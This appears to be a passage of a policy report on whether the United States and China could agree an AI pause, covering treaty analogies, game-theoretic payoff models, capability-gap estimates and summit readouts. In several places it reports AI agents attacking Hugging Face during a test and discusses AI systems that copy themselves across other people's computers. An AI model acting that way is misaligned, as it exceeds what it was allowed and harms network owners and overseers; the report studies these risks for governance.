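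Britain used the same statement to accuse Russia of repeatedly using nerve agents against individuals and of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Britain supports Ukraine in the war, but OPCW staff have confirmed that a Ukrainian report on the attacks used sound methods, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. In October Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of the separate UN procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, which has not changed since 1990, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The procedure may well need updating after so long, but Russia also has an interest in how investigators work.

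Another approach is to lock up the few remaining copies, as was done with the smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over. Only two now officially hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, and the WHO sends teams to check their safety. An AI treaty could similarly confine the weights of a dangerous model to a few guarded sites.

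Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, so the arrangement has worked in the way that matters most. But it has not given the two laboratories a monopoly. The Soviet Union grew smallpox for weapons while a Moscow institute held one of the official collections. In 2014, American staff found forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington. In 2018, Canadian scientists described how they had built the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Locking up model weights has the same limits, since someone may have kept a copy or may be able to train an equivalent, and it comes too late for open-weight models.

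### What AI could borrow

The main advantage of banning AI systems by purpose, rather than limiting computing power, is that better training methods would not make the ban obsolete. Governments could, for example, forbid anyone to build or release an AI system meant to spread across other people's computers. That rule would apply equally to a model with a trillion weights and to one small enough to fit on a TV box.

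A similar treaty on AI would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would learn less from quantity. A tonne of anthrax shows its owner's purpose, but an AI company may run thousands of copies of a model for ordinary customers. Inspectors would also learn little from the weights, since the same model can be used for good or bad purposes. They would learn more from the harness and its instructions, since few honest businesses need software that breaks into computers and installs a model there. Security researchers do need it, as Palisade's experiments showed, so the treaty would have to exempt them, much as the biological convention allows protective research. Cheats could then pass off their work as security research.

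A ban based on purpose also could not bring about a pause, because companies train frontier models for peaceful reasons. Supporters of a pause fear what those models might do whatever the developer's purpose. A rule against hostile purposes would not have covered the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

Incident reporting avoids this problem, because a government can report an escape without admitting bad intent. Governments may lie about accidents, as happened after Sverdlovsk, but AI incidents often leave evidence with somebody else. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Reports from victims could therefore help check those from developers, and governments could exchange both through a channel such as the one Washington and Beijing agreed to in September. A government could more easily hide an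 attack that stayed inside its own country's networks.

Joint response should also carry over to AI. The biological convention commits members to help a country if the Security Council finds that a violation has put it in danger. Disease control works faster because doctors treat patients and trace contacts before anyone knows whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. If an AI system were spreading, rival governments could likewise share details of the flaw it was using and clean infected machines before agreeing on who was to blame.

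Klyman and Piliero suggest sorting AI laboratories into tiers of concern and giving separate agencies the power to authorise them and the power to shut them down. They also suggest rigorous risk assessments, similar to those for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, before companies release advanced systems. These ideas come more from domestic biosafety rules than from the convention, so a country could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

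### Giving up something useful

The ban on biological weapons was easy to accept because its most powerful supporters thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. The comment on *Lessons for AI governance* says his administration considered the weapons militarily useless, which made verification less of a priority. James Lewis, in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because a germ may infect the attacker too. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

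Frontier AI is useful to armies and to almost every business. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no great power will accept limits on something so valuable. They expect China to cheat while American courts make the United States comply, and they cite the Soviet record on arms control as a precedent. They recommend developing AI as fast as possible and denying China the chips.

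Soviet cheating on biological weapons supports part of Dodge and Hochberg's case, but the treaty had no inspectors, so the cheating doesn't show that inspections would fail. They also claim that limits on AI are impossible to verify, because the same model can do harmless and harmful work with no visible change. This is a good objection to policing how people use a model, but a weaker one to limiting large training runs, which need thousands of chips. They say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing their claim about verification.

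The Soviet case is a stronger argument against copying the biological treaty than against arms control in general. The Soviet Union broke a ban that had no inspections to obtain weapons of doubtful value, and governments would have far more reason to break a similar ban on AI. An AI treaty would therefore need stricter checks than the biological convention has ever had.

Stricter checks are also harder for countries to accept. Daley describes a loop in which each side limits inspections for fear of spying, the limits leave doubts about cheating, and critics at home use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections. He proposes systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and let that country see exactly what the inspectors have learned. He says it is still conjecture whether these systems could withstand a hostile government.

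Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) urges governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together before today's choices limit later ones. James Lewis thinks AI agreements are premature and would rather amend existing treaties. He describes a possible pledge by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but considers even that unlikely for now. Such a pledge would still be easier to agree on than a pause, because all three countries have already renounced biological weapons and could keep using AI for everything else.

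## Does competition make a pause irrational?

Competition makes it hard to justify pausing alone, but it doesn't make a joint pause irrational. Two rivals can both gain from stopping together if they see enough danger in racing and each has good reason to think the other has stopped. That confidence is harder to maintain the longer a pause lasts, because a secret programme could catch up faster with every new batch of chips. Copying also affects whether a pause makes sense, since it lets a rival share the leader's gains.

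### The race in one table

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or pause, and score the result from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Racing alone scores 4 because it brings a lead. A joint pause scores 3, a joint race 2, and pausing while the other side races 1. The American score comes first in each pair:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
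| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and score 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on an AI treaty while American courts enforced it, which would leave the United States pausing alone with a score of 1.

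This table leaves out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose racing might cause a catastrophe that hurts both countries, whoever is responsible. Let d be the expected harm to each, meaning its probability multiplied by its size, on the same scale as the scores. Both countries lose d whenever anyone races:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 1 − d, 4 − d |
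| United States races | 4 − d, 1 − d | 2 − d, 2 − d |

If d is above 1, neither country wants to break a joint pause. When d is 2, for example, racing alone is worth only 2, while the joint pause is worth 3. But if one country races, the other does better by racing too, because 2 − d is always more than 1 − d. A country that holds back suffers the harm anyway and also falls behind. It is therefore stable for both countries to pause or for both to race, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

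The table also gives the amount of trust a pause needs. Against a rival that pauses, pausing gains d − 1 compared with racing. Against a rival that races, pausing loses 1. If p is the chance that the rival really will pause, pausing is the better bet when:

p > 1/d

A government that puts d at 1.25 needs to be 80% sure that its rival is complying. If it puts d at 2, it needs to be 50% sure, and at 4, only 25%. A government that sees little danger in AI will therefore demand near-perfect verification, while one that sees great danger might accept much less.

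Inspections can also make cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of exposing a secret programme soon enough for the other country to restart and restore the joint race. Cheating is then worth 4 − d − 2q on average, so keeping the agreement is the better choice if d + 2q is more than 1. Even if there were no danger (d = 0), a better than even chance of timely detection would be enough. Late detection would not help, because the cheating country would already have its lead.

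Both countries have to see the danger. If Washington puts d at 3 and Beijing puts it at 0.5, Beijing would race unless inspections deterred it. Washington would expect that and race too, despite its fears. Persuading a rival that AI is dangerous may therefore matter as much as inspecting its data centres.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would be about as worried. He points out that many leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to those of nuclear war, but they would not be the ones signing a treaty.

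A sufficiently frightened country might even pause first. In the table, one racer is assumed to be as dangerous as two. If a second racer added more than one point of harm, a country would do better to pause alone than to join the race. A second racer is more likely to add that much harm if the main danger comes from rivals cutting corners to beat each other than if any sufficiently advanced AI would be disastrous.

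### How racing affects safety

Countries that race can still choose how carefully to do it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. It then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

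score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and his co-authors worked out where this trade-off settles when every team responds as well as it can to the others. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

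| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, while adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Adding teams then makes it more likely that the winner is very capable and had no need to cut corners.

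Surprisingly, knowing the standings makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risks. When everyone knows the standings, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and leaves a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

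Nobody in the model can stop racing, so information cannot reassure a country that is keeping its promise. The result is therefore a better warning about how a pause might end than an argument against inspections, which would tell each country a lot about the other. Two countries that had inspected each other for years would restart the race knowing exactly how close they were.

The model is also too optimistic about careless teams that lose the race, because only the winner can cause a disaster in it. In reality, a country in second place could still release a dangerous AI that can copy itself.

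### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States has usually led China in AI by several months, although estimates depend on the test and the date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into an index of capability. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

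Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar gap on cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, but in this test the open-weight models were Chinese and the closed ones were American.

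The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a broader range of abilities in April and put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which implies a gap of about six months.

A single release can make the gap appear to vanish. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one coding test. The Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) shows how people reacted. Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world on a broader index, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed it to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

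Estimates published in the autumn disagreed about whether Chinese models were catching up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months. On another index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, although the index had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models.

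The estimates in months are more useful for judging a pause, because a gap of a few points on a benchmark doesn't show how long it would take to close. But these estimates compare only models that companies have released, so they would miss a government's secret programme or a model that a company was keeping to itself.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the United States could pause alone for longer than its lead of about seven months before China overtook it, because a follower learns from the leader and will have less to learn once the leader stops. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published the paper in November as a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all its work.

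Gan splits the follower's progress into two parts:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (gap to the leader)

The second part is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Each month it closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, so it slows down as the gap narrows.

Suppose the gap is 100 points when the leader stops. The follower is gaining 16.7 points a month, of which 3.4 come from its own research and 13.3 from the leader. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But once it has closed half the gap, it gains only about 6.7 points a month from the leader and 10 in total. Near the end it has little more than its own 3.4. The general formula is:

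catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In this example u is about 3.9 and δ is 0.133, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

The leader could also slow down without stopping. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader's research is at least as fast as the follower's own. In Gan's full model, which also includes growing computing power and AI that speeds up research, the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's full-speed research at the same level of capability. The leader could therefore slow down a great deal and stay in front, although its lead would shrink.

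This weakens the argument that China would race past a paused United States, but the 12-month figure is an estimate. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. The result was that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the real share is lower, a paused leader has less time before the follower catches up.

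Gan also estimates how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe in his scenario, which begins once AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models. He puts the risk at 80% if both countries race from that point. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%, though a joint pause could last longer.

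Stopping alone looks surprisingly attractive on these numbers, which assume that the first country to develop AI better than human scientists in every field somehow removes the danger from both countries' systems. Without that assumption, stopping alone for 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The scenario is invented and very dangerous, so the comparison between the percentages matters more than their exact values.

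### Why a joint pause could run out of time

Gan next asks when a joint pause would last. He scores the outcomes for each country as 3.2 for racing alone, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a joint race and 0.6 for pausing alone. These scores already include the risk of catastrophe, which is higher if both countries race. They are still in the same order as in the first table, so without inspections both countries would race.

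In the model, a country that cheats and gets away with it scores 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat scores only 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Both countries must also be willing to pay for the inspections. Gan's condition for cooperation is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a joint race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring.

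This condition becomes harder to meet over time. Both countries stop improving their models during the pause but keep adding chips, and in Gan's model computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Inspectors have less time to detect the cheating, so they must look harder, which costs more.

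| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying for a gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Monitoring stops being worthwhile when the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months. In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, more than three times as long.

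The two governments could make the pause last longer. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until at least month 31.8. If both countries did the same amount of safety research, and inspectors confirmed it, cooperation would be worth more and the pause in the original example would last until month 25.5. But if a country needed two months to restart after discovering that the other was cheating, the pause could last only until month 10.9.

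### Testing Gan's assumptions

The 18.9-month figure depends heavily on scores that Gan chose. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also just illustrative. If that cost doubled, the countries would never agree to pause.

Gan also tried replacing his chosen risks with the more extreme ones from his own scenario. A race would then be so dangerous at first that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart it. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much milder risk, a pause is worth less because racing is less dangerous, so cooperation collapses almost immediately. The pause in Gan's main example therefore depends on the danger being high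 enough to make cooperation worthwhile but low enough to make the threat of restarting believable.

The model's follower is also very weak on its own. Its research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its own computing power. Real Chinese companies do have much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But a secret government programme could pool chips from many companies. If the follower's research matched what the leader could do with about 7% of its computing power, the last workable date for the pause would move from month 18.9 to month 8. A follower with as many chips as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the pause could then not start without cheaper monitoring.

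Gan's main example also assumes that the leader would need 12 months of secret work to gain a decisive advantage, no matter how many chips it had added. If more chips speed up the leader's cheating too, the limit moves to month 12.4. Beijing would have good reason to worry about this, since the United States has more computing power.

It is also unclear whether cheating would achieve much. In the model, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. The follower therefore has much less reason to cheat unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it in a cyberattack or a war.

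Deterrence in Gan's model is also weak. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Few governments would accept that risk to their security. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Gan counts only the money spent on inspections, not the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn.

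The easiest assumption to change might be that both countries keep adding chips. A treaty could cap new chips as well as training runs, and the limit would stop getting closer if neither country's research capacity grew. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the limit would come at month 10.9. More efficient training methods should have a similar effect to extra chips, which is another reason for a treaty to restrict research.

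Finally, Gan and the payoff table both treat each country as one decision-maker. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese competitors that take turns near the front. Beijing would have to hold all of its companies to an agreement, and Washington would have to restrain companies that stand to make a great deal of money. But a government can force its own companies to stop together, which no one can do to two superpowers.

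These objections cast doubt on the 18.9-month date more than on the idea of a clock. When Gan made the two countries more alike, changed their stakes or let the leader's window shrink, cheating still became quicker as the pause went on. A government deciding whether to join a pause should therefore ask how fast its rival could catch up at the end of the pause as well as at the beginning.

### When the loser can copy the winner

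A country gains less by racing ahead if its rival can copy its advances. Suppose AI poses no danger, but a paused country can copy a share k of the lead that its rival gains by racing. The rival's score for racing alone falls from 4 to 4 − 2k, and the paused country's score rises from 1 to 1 + k. With perfect copying (k = 1), both score 2, the same as if both had raced. If k is 0.6, racing alone scores 2.8, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause. Copying can therefore make a pause stable even when neither country fears AI.

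Real copying helps less, because it depends on how the leader uses its model. A company that sells access to a model exposes the model's answers to anyone who wants to train on them. A government that trained a model in secret for its own intelligence service would expose much less. Copying therefore reduces the reward for open, commercial racing more than the reward for a secret breakout, and the secret breakout is what a treaty would most need to deter.

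American officials believe that a lot of copying already happens. The Korea Times reported that three US security agencies said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models through "malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese companies deny that this explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Both the agencies and the companies have an interest in whether Chinese success is seen as theft.

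Distillation may also pass on only some of a model's abilities. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in coding but was far behind them at exploiting security flaws, and the technology news site The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. The evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker at security is limited, because CAISI estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

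If American companies got better at preventing distillation, they would have more time to respond to cheating, which would make a pause easier to police. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. But better protection would also give the leader more reason to break a pause, because it would keep more of what it gained by racing.

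Theft of the weights would be far more disruptive than diffusion, which closes the gap gradually. A thief who copied the leader's best model could close it in an afternoon. Gan measures the leader's safety margin as the time a rival needs to catch up, which a theft would cut to zero. The leader might not know it had lost its margin. Even a false rumour of theft could undermine a pause, because a government that believed it would have to assume its rival could move ahead immediately.

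Gan finds that if the two countries had equal capability and computing power, cooperation would depend on how large a lead a cheater needed for a decisive advantage. If it needed 12 months, a pause could last until month 12.4. If it needed only six, a pause could not start at his baseline monitoring cost.

Publishing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone, including countries and companies outside the agreement. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in the first part of 2026. Open release also benefits the United States. The American coding company Cursor built one of its models on a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Decoder. A pause between Washington and Beijing would not stop either government's rivals from using models that were already public, so the two governments would have to watch more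 competitors than the payoff table includes.

An escaped AI system would change the race differently, because the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. An American model could spread through Chinese computers, or the reverse, and a country that had paused would be as exposed as one that was racing. This danger raises d for both countries in the payoff table. It strengthens the case for a joint pause but gives neither country a reason to pause alone, unless pausing alone would make an escape much less likely.

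Gan does not model an escape, but one of his variations is similar. In it, the first country to finish no longer removes the danger for both, so the follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe after the leader has won. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 79%, compared with 7% in his main version. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower, which does less safety research and keeps developing AI after the pause.

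The follower could reduce that danger by copying the leader's safety research. In the same variation, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months faces a 94% chance of catastrophe if the follower learns nothing from its safety work, and a 47% chance if the follower adopts half of its safety progress. A leader worried about its rival's mistakes would therefore have a selfish reason to share its safety research, as long as that research did not also help the rival build more powerful AI.

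## What have Washington and Beijing said and agreed?

Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold government talks about AI and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has accepted a pause, foreign inspectors or limits on AI training.

After each meeting the two governments give separate accounts, which diplomats call readouts. On AI, the accounts often differ.

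| Meeting | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The written summary does not mention AI | The two governments will hold talks on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents |
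| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions (said in an interview), and there will be "joint guardrails" | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

### The first talks, 2023 to 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The biggest step came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

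Both sides gave up little by making that promise. The United States had already made it alone in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and neither government wanted software to start a nuclear war. The statement also included no way to verify compliance. One would be hard to design, because nuclear command systems are among the things countries guard most closely.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the Geneva talks partly as a way to steady its overall relationship with the United States, much as it had used climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in managing specific risks from AI.

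Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. That is a bad sign for a long pause, such as the five-year one proposed by the AI Futures Project, which would have to last through at least one American presidential election.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and Chinese promises to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, but does not mention AI.

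Two days after the White House published that list, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said much the same, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, but only Beijing treated the talks as a formal result of the summit.

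Both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). This shared interest in non-proliferation resembles the one that brought Washington and Moscow together in the 1960s. Two leading powers can agree to keep a weapon from others without giving up anything themselves. But keeping AI from gangs would be harder, because they can download the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. A serious agreement would require Beijing to restrict what its companies release.

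### A channel for incidents

After Xi came to Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. It also said the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on crisis communications between their militaries.

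Washington and Beijing did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both countries would use Trump's term, "super intelligence". In its statement, as Reuters reported it in September, China referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it valued Washington's use of the new term, but did not promise to adopt it. China's account of the November meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

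More importantly, it is unclear what the channel obliges either government to do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what notice each side would have to give the other. This was no clearer two months later, when the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a system for notifying each other of serious incidents. Unless the two governments agree on when they must notify each other, each can choose whether to use the channel.

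The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the details of a warning rule would matter. If each government had to warn the other once it knew that one of its own country's AI systems was responsible for an attack, Washington would have called Beijing a week after this one ended, when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A rule covering any large automated attack, whoever was behind it, could bring a warning within hours. But then a government would have to tell its rival about a weakness in its own country's networks before it was fixed.

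If criminals in a third country released a Chinese open-weight model that copied itself across American computers, Beijing might not know about the attack and so have nothing to report. Washington would know, but would want the Chinese developer's help in understanding the model. The channel would be most useful if engineers could use it to exchange technical details, but neither government has said whether they could.

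### Humans in military decisions

Xi and Trump next met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military operations.

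Bessent went further on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

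Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. The first covered "any" military decision. In the second, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first would apply to a drone choosing its own target, but the second might allow drones to choose targets if a general had ordered the operation.

The United States could probably accept the narrow version without changing its plans. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The wide version would be much harder to reconcile with that command.

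A person could also be "involved" but have little control, like an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA (a broadcaster owned by the US government) that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

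Trump made a broader announcement on 20 November, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin addressed nuclear weapons more formally. They issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The declaration sets no limits either, but it gives the three governments a shared text.

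### Why this is not arms control

An arms limitation agreement such as New START caps each side's weapons and lets the other side check compliance. Washington and Beijing have announced nothing on AI that does either. The talks and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely. The promise on military decisions is closer to a shared principle, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

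People usually compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but the crisis had pushed them towards both steps, so it is hard to say that the hotline led to the ban. The hotline did not remove any missiles, and the two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

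Confidence-building measures could still make a pause easier to keep. With a working communication channel, a government that heard a rumour of stolen model weights could ask the other government about it before restarting its own programme. Even if it doubted the answer, it would have a reason to wait a day.

The channel does not exist yet. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that a key test was whether the two governments could turn their leaders' agreements into working arrangements, so that not every dispute needed a president. For now, much depends on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." but he has about two years left in office.

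### The American case against slowing down

Bessent separates the military promise from the wider competition. He told CNBC that the United States is ahead and "must stay ahead", and that its own frontier companies are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In this view, a pause would weaken that defence.

Bessent also claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. This is wrong, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models have also carried out break-ins. His argument is better if he means that criminals can freely use Chinese open-weight models. But defenders could keep using existing American models during a pause on training new ones. The case against a pause is therefore strongest if attackers would keep getting better models while defenders did not, which could happen if China continued training alone or if the pause did not cover open-weight developers.

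Trump's position is less clear. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Yet Frudd quotes him telling Fox News after the same summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

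The two positions are consistent if Trump objects to a global authority but not to rules that he negotiates with Xi himself. That would rule out an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency but still allow a deal between the two countries. However, he also said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause long enough to matter would probably greatly reduce the value of American AI companies, so he would be unlikely to accept one.

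He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". A leader who sees so little danger is likely to demand near-perfect verification, which does not yet exist.

### What Beijing asks for

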